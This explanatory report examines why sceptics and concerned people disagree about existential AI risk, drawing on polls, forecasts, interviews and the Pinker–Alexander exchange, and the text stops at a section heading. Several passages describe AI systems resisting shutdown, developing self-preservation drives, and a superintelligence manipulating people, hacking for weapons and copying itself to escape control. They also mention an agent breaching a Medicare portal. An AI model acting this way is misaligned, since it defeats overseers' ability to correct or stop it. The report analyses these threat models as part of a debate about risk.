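# Why people disagree about AI risk, and whether a shared information tool could narrow the gap

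## Who doubts that advanced AI is dangerous, and how wide is the gap?

The dispute over AI risk is about whether artificial intelligence could cause a disaster as large as human extinction. Several companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at almost all intellectual work. People who worry about this argue that such a system could end up with goals its makers did not intend, that people might not notice in time, and that the system could then resist correction and take control because it would be more capable than its overseers. Some also fear that a group could deliberately misuse a powerful system, for example to design a pathogen. Doubters find at least one step in these scenarios implausible. Many still take other harms from AI seriously, such as lost jobs or fraud.

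An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, though researchers' definitions vary, so their figures are not always comparable. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A person's *p(doom)*, originally a half-joking term, is the probability they give to AI causing an existential catastrophe or a close variant. A *superforecaster* is a generalist with a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments, where contestants assign probabilities to future events and organisers score them against what happens.

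In this report, a *sceptic* is someone who has heard the case for catastrophic AI risk and gives that risk a low probability or a low priority. The term implies no blame. The *concerned* give the risk a high probability. Both groups include well-informed people. When the Forecasting Research Institute recruited members of each for a study, the median sceptic put the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.12%, and the median concerned participant put it at 20%, more than 160 times as high.

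### Four audiences

Writers on AI risk often group at least four audiences together as "the sceptics", though what persuades one may not persuade another.

AI researchers disagree about the danger even though they know the technology at first hand. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on neural networks. Hinton warns that AI could cause human extinction, while LeCun thinks this fear is misplaced. In surveys, the median researcher has put the chance of extinction or a comparable outcome at around 5%, but answers vary widely.

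Generalist forecasters, especially superforecasters, base their credibility on a scored record rather than technical training. As a group, they have given much lower estimates of the risk than people who specialise in AI risk. Their record comes mostly from questions that resolved within months or a few years, and people disagree about how well it predicts their accuracy on a question about 2100.

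Public intellectuals and policymakers seldom put a number on the danger. Their positions combine a belief about the danger with a judgement about strategy. US President Donald Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk, according to *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026). *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, Associated Press, 2026) reports that he also opposes slowing AI development for fear that China would gain an advantage. Better evidence about misalignment would be relevant to his dismissal of the risk, but it would leave most of the argument about China intact, since someone with a p(doom) of 10% could also make that argument.

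Pollsters often question the general public about AI but almost never ask for a probability. Many people have probably not encountered the argument for AI risk in any detail, so they are not sceptics in the strict sense even when they dismiss the risk.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans say they are at least somewhat concerned about the danger from advanced AI. In September 2026 Quinnipiac University asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. The question is easy to say yes to because it has two hedges ("could" and "potentially") and asks about concern rather than probability. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2% may reasonably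 be very concerned.

The polling firm Public First came closer to asking about likelihood in a survey for *Politico* on 13–15 September, which asked adults to grade the risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Express Tribune reports that 17% of the 2,064 respondents chose "almost certain", 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that only 22% in the same poll saw a very small risk or none. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published that week, also found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, though this covers harms far short of destroying humanity.

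The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports a smaller figure from a plainer question. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters, taken between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI.

Within four months, pollsters got 27%, 63% and 73% from roughly the same public. Some of the difference may reflect a real change in opinion, since the lowest figure predates September, when Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for a slowdown and warnings about rogue AI agents filled the news. Wording probably accounts for more of it. An older YouGov survey shows how loosely people use words like "likely". In that survey, 44% of Americans called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. It is hard to believe that a quarter of Americans expect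 an alien invasion to wipe out humanity in a way that affects how they act. The safest reading of the 2026 polls is that most Americans reject the sceptics' view that the risk is negligible, but most also stop short of calling extinction likely.

How pollsters recruit respondents also affects the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and excluded polls based on opt-in online panels, which anyone can join. Roser's reason is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. All five surveys found more Americans negative than positive about AI. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Another 37% chose the middle option, which suggests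 that headline figures depend a lot on whether a pollster offers one.

People can also fear for human survival without accepting the argument about misalignment. When the Quinnipiac University Poll asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, the Foundation for American Innovation set loss of human control against economic disruption, and voters leaned towards the economy. Yet most people seem to find loss of control plausible once a pollster describes the system. Mousicos (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, describes a survey by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette that defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of 1,000 registered voters, 61% expected humans to keep little or no control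 over it, and 58% opposed companies building it.

### The split by party

Until recently, political affiliation was a poor predictor of who worried about AI. The research site Clearer Thinking found in data from October 2025 that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that all demographic traits together explained 8% of the variation. The pattern is less clear in 2026. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 45% of conservatives and 42% of liberals were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023. By September 2026, 44% of conservatives and 61% of liberals were concerned.

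The size of the gap between the parties depends heavily on the question. On the pace of AI, YouGov (2026) found the parties five points apart around the end of May, while the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe found them about 25 points apart in late September. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) asked how serious the risks are and found a similarly wide gap in the share answering "very serious".

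| What respondents said | When (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May–1 June | 71% | 66% | YouGov |
| More concerned than excited | June | 56% | 49% | Roser |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 13–15 September | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
| Development should pause | 13–15 September | 58% (Harris voters) | 44% (Trump voters) | The Express Tribune |
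| Concerned about AI ending humanity | September | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | YouGov |
| Risks from AI are "very serious" | 18–21 September | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| AI is developing too fast | 24–28 September | about 75% | about 50% | Ortutay and Sanders |

The table can't establish that a party divide opened over the summer, because the pollsters and their questions differ, though Trump's public stand against a slowdown could explain such a divide. In the *Politico* poll, which asked the same people both questions, Harris and Trump voters were ten points apart on the danger and 14 apart on a pause. Landymore notes that the 17% who called the danger almost certain split evenly between Harris and Trump voters.

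### A danger that few people rank

The Argument also asked voters in its poll to name their top two issues, and 6% named AI. This measures *salience*, or how high people rank an issue among those they care about, rather than how likely they think a harm is. Exactly 25% of voters said AI extinction was likely but didn't name AI as a top issue. About 2% said extinction was likely and did name AI, which is roughly one in 14 of those who expect extinction. The rate among all other voters was about one in 18, a difference too small to distinguish from rounding. Believing that AI will probably end humanity seems to have almost no bearing on whether a voter considers it a top issue.

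The title's "Don't care" goes too far, because respondents could choose only two issues, and a voter who chose prices and healthcare may still want something done about AI. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People rate the issue highly when asked about it alone, but it ranks much lower when they have to choose among issues. The June figure may also be out of date, since the September polls did not repeat the ranking question. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the results for The Argument, worried that only a crisis would make the issue a higher priority. Lakshya Jain, the outlet's director of political data, compared it with abortion, where the polls gave little warning of how hard opinion would turn against Republicans once the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*.

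### What a tool might change

An information tool, whether a chatbot or a map of the arguments, could therefore succeed in several different ways. The easiest to measure is a change in *stated probability*, by asking people for their p(doom) before and after showing them the tool. This may be the wrong target for most of the American public. If a voter already calls extinction likely but ranks AI below ten other issues, a campaign would have to raise the priority that voter gives AI rather than their probability estimate.

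*Willingness to act* is a separate question, and polls measure it badly. In the *Politico* poll, 48% chose a pause, on the ground that AI is already "good enough", over continued development for its benefits. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found just under two-thirds in favour of an immediate pause until developers prove safety. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. Support for a halt thus ranges from under a third to nearly two-thirds depending on the alternatives offered, and respondents did not have to give anything up for any of these answers. People's estimates of the risk also don't reliably predict whether they support action. Someone who puts the risk at 1% may back a pause because everyone's life is at stake, while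 someone who puts it at 30% may oppose one because they believe rival countries would carry on regardless.

*Accuracy* is the hardest of the four to measure. Suppose the world reaches 2100 without a catastrophe. The sceptic who said 0.12% had given that outcome a probability of 99.88%, and the concerned forecaster who said 20% had given it 80%. The ratio is about 1.25, so even after three-quarters of a century, the outcome would favour the sceptic's forecast only slightly. If a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. Researchers who care about accuracy therefore have to rely on questions that will be answered sooner, such as what AI systems can do by a given year, and on whether people have the relevant facts right.

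A tool therefore doesn't succeed just by making readers more worried. If the true risk is close to 1%, a tool that moves a reader's estimate from 1% to 20% has misled that reader. A tool that reassures people when the danger is large misleads them too. Two people can also settle on an estimate between their original ones and both be wrong, or stay as far apart as before but understand much better why they disagree.

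A rise in average worry also doesn't mean that a *belief gap*, the difference between two groups' stated probabilities for the same event, has narrowed. In YouGov's figures, which measure concern rather than probability, liberals became far more worried about AI ending humanity between 2023 and 2026, while conservatives' concern hardly changed. Anyone who had caused that shift could claim to have raised public concern, but would also have widened the difference between the two groups from three points to 17.

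## What reasons do doubters give, and how have they been answered?

Two interviewers asked doubters for their reasons in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Their findings are now dated, because some of the doubts concerned abilities that AI has since acquired.

For *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, Trötzmüller (2022) interviewed 22 effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Each either found it implausible that general AI could cause human extinction without deliberate misuse, or thought the movement overrated AI safety. Trötzmüller recruited them through the movement's online groups, with an invitation aimed at people who found the concern overblown. The interviews show the range of objections but not which ones are common, because Trötzmüller didn't count how often each came up. Most of the 22 knew the subject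 fairly well. Only 10% had spent less than ten hours on it, half had spent 10 to 50 hours, and the rest had spent at least 100. Trötzmüller found few of the arguments convincing and still believed the risk was substantial.

Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, most of whom had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Maheen Shermohammed and Gates later analysed 97 of the interviews. About three-quarters of the researchers expected AI roughly as general as human intelligence to arrive eventually, though some thought it was centuries away. They were split on whether developers would struggle to give such a system the goals they intended, and on whether it would have reason to resist being switched off. Those who doubted these problems often said that ordinary development and testing would catch them, or that nobody would design a system's objective that way.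 Gates chose people for their publications rather than their doubts, so these interviews are the better guide to how common such views were among researchers at the time.

### AI will not become capable enough

Several of Trötzmüller's interviewees thought AI was too limited to be dangerous. One said that worrying about AI in 2022 was much like worrying about it in the 1990s, when the chess computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, because little had changed since then except better statistical learning. A translator had heard for decades that machines would soon take over translation, but still had to correct their mistakes.

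These objections have become harder to defend. The philosopher Dan Williams lists some of the reasons in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026). One measure of progress is the length of software task that leading systems complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person needs. That length has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's AI, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams is a sceptic, but he thinks a responsible sceptic has to accept this progress and stop predicting that it is about to stall. Some doubters still expect AI to reach a limit. Newport maintains in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI are unable to build superintelligence.

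The psychologist Steven Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander argued publicly about AI risk in autumn 2026. Alexander, who puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a debate. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined, saying that formal debates reward zingers, but stood by his earlier claim that most doom scenarios are "preposterous". His first example was the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that turns everything, including human bodies, into paperclips.

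Pinker first argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that anyone can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. He says any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good reason to think progress will stop just short of human level. He added that abilities improve together, so the models that translate best also write the best sonnets and make the best political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He also noted that in 2022, when GPT-3 had trouble adding one trophy to two, Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures.

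Alexander has the stronger argument on whether AI will keep improving. Pinker's point about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss, because the most spectacular recent results are in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof without new data about the world. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models, and a different result would greatly weaken what remains of Pinker's objection.

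### AI is a tool without drives

Pinker has also ridiculed the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a line that commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* quote in exasperation. In Pinker's view, evolution gave people ambition, and engineers have no reason to build it into software. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees made the point more technically, arguing that a model learns only what its training rewards or penalises, so avoiding the off switch can't become part of its objective unless developers penalise it for being switched off.

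The standard reply is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. A chess program protects its queen because losing it makes winning less likely. It does this without any desire for power, and nobody has to reward queen protection separately. Similarly, a system that can plan ahead and represent the possibility of being switched off could work out that a shutdown would stop it from finishing its task.

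This answers the claim that a dangerous AI would need human-like drives, but it doesn't show that training will produce systems that pursue a goal as single-mindedly as a chess program pursues checkmate. Alexander thinks systems can acquire goals their makers never intended, and Pinker's side can answer that developers train these systems to be helpful. That disagreement is about how training works in practice, and better evidence could narrow it. Severin Field's survey of AI experts found a similar divide between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

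One version of the tool argument holds that a person will always check an AI's solution before anyone puts it into practice. An interviewee told Trötzmüller this in 2022, and couldn't see why anyone would let the AI both devise a solution and carry it out. But companies evidently do let AI systems act on their own. By September 2026, *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman, 2026) was discussing an OpenAI agent that had breached a Medicare portal. People still dispute whether such incidents are evidence about extinction, and Jerry Kaplan, interviewed in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), thinks the doomers are wrong despite them. An agent can break into a computer system because its instructions were careless, even if it has no aim of its own that conflicts with its makers'.

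### People can switch it off, or not build it

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then at Google's parent company, asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to exterminate them and turn the computers off. Pinker's advice about an all-powerful, tamperproof doomsday computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy and chips, and so would try to preserve them. Swoboda and colleagues combine these remarks into a single argument:

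1. A superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only after the world had passed several checkpoints.
2. The checkpoints include building the system, giving up control of the resources it needs, automating the whole economy, giving it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failing to shut it down once it becomes a threat.
3. People have an opportunity to intervene at every checkpoint.

It follows that people can prevent the catastrophe by making good decisions along the way.

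The third premise is the weak one. Swoboda and colleagues argue that once a superintelligence exists, the later checkpoints offer little protection. The system could earn money by trading, manipulate people, get weapons by hacking and copy itself to other machines before anyone tried to switch it off. People would have a better chance of stopping before they build it, but they would have to recognise the danger beforehand and all hold back. New abilities have often surprised developers, and competition gives companies a reason to play down risks. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory paused.

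Their case against the later checkpoints depends heavily on defining a superintelligence as better than people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion, which more or less guarantees that it can outwit its overseers. Someone who expects AI to be brilliant at programming but mediocre at manipulating people can reasonably think the off switch will work for a long time. The case against relying on the first checkpoint is stronger, because it rests on how companies have behaved. Pinker offered "don't build one" as a reason not to worry. Campaigners for a pause want much the same thing, but they doubt that companies will hold back without pressure. Schmidt had changed his position by 2023 and called AI an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use.

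The argument that AI's dependence on people limits the risk remains unresolved. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a satire that awards points to each side, reports that Pinker regards AI's reliance on human-made chips and electricity as a safeguard, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Who is right depends partly on how quickly the economy comes to run without human labour.

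### Society adapts slowly and has time

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal, and stress in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that the word doesn't mean mundane. Such technologies transform society, but in their view the speed at which people and organisations change limits how quickly this happens.

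In *The missing quadrant*, Kapoor and colleagues sort views about AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. Many AI chief executives take only the potential seriously, and so do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who assume that slowing AI's progress is the main way to stay safe. People who take only the obstacles seriously treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to take both seriously. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask how testing could become faster without becoming unsafe.

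The main reply is that AI may shorten the time available by speeding up its own development. Williams cites an assessment by the research organisation METR, which found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their previous rate, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. Kapoor and colleagues also take this possibility seriously, but they object that most tests of it use tasks with easily verified answers, and success on those tasks may not predict success at open-ended research.

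Slow adoption also protects against some dangers better than others. A hospital that declines to use AI delays AI's effects on the hospital itself, but its patients could still be infected by a pathogen that someone else designed with AI's help. Kapoor and colleagues plan for this kind of problem. They expect highly capable models to stay widely available and call resilience, society's ability to withstand harm, the most neglected defence.

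This objection has held up better over the past four years than any other objection to the danger itself, but it supports a narrower conclusion than many doubters want. Williams concludes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive, and that at most they show that believers in imminent superintelligence are wrong about speed and scale. The strongest arguments don't dispute where AI is heading. One interviewee told Trötzmüller that general AI was more than 50 years away, but also said that a 20-year timeline would justify a lot of effort on safety, even with poor odds of success. Timing was a *crux* for that person, meaning a question whose answer would change their view of the main question.

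### Long chains of reasoning are unreliable

Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes Pinker's complaint that people worried about AI start from a couple of assumptions and then add "one dubious assumption after another". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose own work critics accuse of endangering the world, object to the kind of evidence given for AI risk. They say Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the closest thing to a canonical case for doom, relies on vague theory, parables and analogies.

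If a catastrophe requires five steps, its probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given the steps before it. Five steps at 80% each give about 33%, while five at 50% give about 3%. Small disagreements about each step therefore produce a large disagreement about the overall probability. With five equally likely steps, the median sceptic's forecast of 0.12% corresponds to about 26% a step, and the median concerned forecaster's 20% to about 72%.

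The calculation misleads if the steps are badly chosen. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees listed five claims that would all have to be true before they took the threat seriously: there is a point of no return, nobody can detect it until it has passed, it hasn't passed yet, acting today could make reaching it less likely, and people can work out how to act. Only the first two are reasons to expect a catastrophe. If the third is false, the danger is greater, and the last two are about whether anything would help. Someone could therefore reject the last three claims and still have a high p(doom).

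There may also be many routes to disaster. If 50 developers each had an independent 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. Real developers' chances wouldn't be independent, since they use similar methods and learn from each other's mistakes, but the example shows that multiplying probabilities can raise an estimate as well as lower it. People can also confuse the chance of one detailed scenario with the chance of disaster by any route. Pinker (2026) opens *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* with a passage from "AI 2027", a forecast that Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI covers the prairies with factories and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. That exact sequence is very unlikely, as any detailed story about the future is, but Alexander's estimate of one in five to one in three covers every way AI might cause extinction.

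According to Robbins, Pinker calls such estimates "moods with decimal points". This is a fair criticism of their precision, since there are no past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, but it applies equally to 0.12%. Williams gives a better reason for starting low: extraordinary events are rare, so a claim that one is imminent needs strong evidence. How low to start depends on the comparison, because transformations on this scale are almost unknown in history, but so is the technology that might cause one. The objection to long chains therefore justifies wide uncertainty and a demand for concrete evidence, but not confidence that the risk is negligible.

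### Talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause drew more than 30,000 signatures, along with sharp criticism from people who work on AI policy. *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the dispute as a sign of an emerging conflict, rooted in identity, between people concerned with AI's existing social effects and people concerned with powerful future systems. Many in the first camp argue that discussion of extinction draws attention away from harms such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues reduce the argument to two premises:

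1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, helps technology executives to dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to focus on future systems.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues find most of the first premise unsupported. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that. Executives are prominent in policy debates, but they are in other industries too, where they have usually played risks down. Politicians have continued to deal with present harms. For example, Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The second premise fails as a general rule because attention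 to one kind of risk can increase attention to another, though Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real.

Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. It consists mostly of examples from 2023 and 2024, and co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter. Experiments on the public test the claim more directly. Still, anyone who says that extinction talk crowds out other concerns now has to show it, and those who argued this in 2023 haven't. Korman claims instead that the laboratories' own fixation on a coming "machine god" aggravates ordinary security failures like the Medicare breach. Evidence about public attention or legislation can't settle that claim, which is about priorities inside the companies.

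Swoboda and colleagues also examine a related argument that ordinary human failings are the real problem. They call it the Argument from Human Frailty:

1. AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as recklessness, ignorance or malice.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant failings.
3. People already have other good reasons to reduce those failings.
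4. If all this is true, scenarios about superintelligence or AI takeover need few resources of their own.

The last premise fails because society can work on both problems, and may need to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most. The first premise is also weak, because researchers working separately could each act sensibly and still create a danger when someone combined their results. A defender can call that a failure of coordination and therefore a human frailty, but then every technological accident would count as one, and the premise would have almost no content. The second premise is doubtful because people may be unable to overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. The advice about careful design and regulation is still good, and most people concerned about AI risk would also accept it.

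### The warners have interests or share a subculture

Finally, some doubters distrust the people giving the warnings. They argue, for example, that AI companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful, or to win rules that shut out competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that people without a stake in the companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, over half gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Some of those who warn have lost money by doing so. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity when he quit Anthropic in September 2026. Company leaders also held these views before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed.

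Alexander overstates the independence of some witnesses, since Geoffrey Hinton worked at Google until 2023, but the evidence still refutes the claim that the whole concern is a marketing exercise. Companies could still use a sincere concern to their advantage. Doubters can have financial interests too. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, argues that industry insiders and political groups are promoting the claim that AI safety is a paid influence campaign, but agrees that well-funded groups warning about AI deserve scrutiny too.

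The other version is about community rather than money. Trötzmüller's interviewees described a movement that looked like a cult around Yudkowsky, in which people gained status by working on AI risk and then found it hard to admit that the problem might be small. One worried that the belief came from a few admired thinkers and that outsiders seldom reached it on their own. In *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, Duncan (2026) traces abusive experiments and race science in the community around Yudkowsky and argues that this history matters now that its alumni want the public's trust on AI.

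Alexander's evidence about Amodei makes this objection stronger. A 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky shows that Amodei was concerned before he had any commercial motive, but also that his concern came from the community the doubters distrust. The survey of researchers is a better answer, because few of the academics in it are likely to belong to that community. Hinton's change of mind helps for the same reason.

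Neither version of the objection can show that the risk is low, because people with bad motives or odd friends can still be right. But the objection does matter when deciding how much weight to give their testimony. Someone who can follow the technical arguments can set the warners' motives aside, but most people can't check those arguments and have to decide whom to believe.

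## Does doubt come from unfamiliar arguments, different assumptions or distrust?

Some doubters may never have seen a good version of the case for AI risk. Others know it well but start from different assumptions, and still others distrust the people who make it. Each of these causes calls for a different tool. A clear explainer could help people who don't know the arguments. For people who know them and still disagree, a tool would have to find the assumption that divides them from those who accept the case. For people who distrust those making the case, who writes an explainer may matter more than its contents.

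### Whether doubters know the arguments

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Yampolskiy (2021) attributed much of the doubt about AI risk to ignorance, writing that many commentators seemed unaware of the literature and others had met only weak versions of the arguments. Yampolskiy argued that even AI researchers may lack the relevant expertise, much as an expert on cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. The paper also likened doubters to people who deny climate change, a comparison that assumes the question is as settled as climate science.

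Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. Respondents rated their familiarity with eight technical concepts and their agreement with nine statements, which Field drew from Vael Gates's interviews with researchers.

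The answers formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs won't have goals of their own, that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation. The clusters overlap despite their opposing labels. Of all respondents, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% must have agreed with both statements.

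Respondents who knew the safety concepts were more concerned. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. People who knew it better tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. Scalable oversight covers ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people. Of the respondents who knew this concept, 15% agreed that people can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field concludes that some scepticism may stem more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

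The correlation only weakly supports that conclusion. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, so the same pattern would appear even if the reading changed nobody's mind. Believers in astrology presumably know more of its vocabulary than sceptics do, but few people would expect a course in astrology to convince the sceptics.

The safety researchers may also account for much of the correlation between familiarity and concern. Their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.6 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry. They also know the vocabulary from their work. If they stood out as much in familiarity as they did in concern, they alone would produce most of the correlation. Field's questions also tested whether people knew the terms, which isn't the same as knowing the ideas. Half the respondents expected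 self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, which is close to what instrumental convergence predicts, but far fewer knew that term well.

Field also ran a randomised experiment, which is a better test of whether teaching persuades. Each participant read one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *Wired* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention existential risk. Participants became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached this stage, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have missed a small or moderate effect. The result is a reason to doubt that a short article will change experts'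 minds, but it is weak evidence about the effect of a course or a long conversation.

Some of the readers' comments are more informative than the averages. One reader objected that the text extrapolated naively from a set of data points. Another wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Both readers had seen an argument for AI risk and rejected it. So had most of the effective altruists Trötzmüller interviewed, few of whom were new to the subject.

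If unfamiliarity were the main cause of doubt, newcomers should also start out less worried than people who know the arguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey that didn't find this pattern. At a public event at Harvard in March 2026, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded. They were surveyed before and after Soares gave a talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and answered counterarguments that Kestin put forward. Their estimates before the talk had no significant relationship to how much they had heard about the subject. However, the audience was unusual, since its median estimate was already around 50%.

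After the talk, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them. The study had no control group. Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study, so some attendees may have given the answers they thought the organisers wanted. The result measures persuasion rather than accuracy, but it suggests that an explainer has more effect on people who haven't made up their minds than on experts who have.

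Results for the general public depend on how knowledge is measured. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults published by the Future of Life Institute, included a 16-question quiz on what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 79% called possible human extinction a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, so a respondent could score well partly by being suspicious of AI. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert leaned the other way, with 46% supporting unrestricted development.

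Better-chosen material might still reach experts. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Burns (2022) had about 28 randomly selected authors from three machine-learning conferences read or watch eight introductions to AI safety and rate how much they liked each one, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. The participants preferred technical pieces by machine-learning researchers, and their favourite was Jacob Steinhardt's series "More is Different for AI". They gave the lowest ratings to an essay by Ajeya Cotra and a talk by Joe Carlsmith, both popular among effective altruists. Many wanted empirical evidence and disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear.

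Researchers can like an introduction without being persuaded by it. Commenters told Gates and Burns that Steinhardt's series barely mentions existential risk, while Cotra and Carlsmith argue directly that AI poses such a risk. The researchers may have preferred the pieces with the most modest claims. They also knew who had written each piece, so the ratings could partly reflect the writers' standing in the field.

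### The same evidence from different starting points

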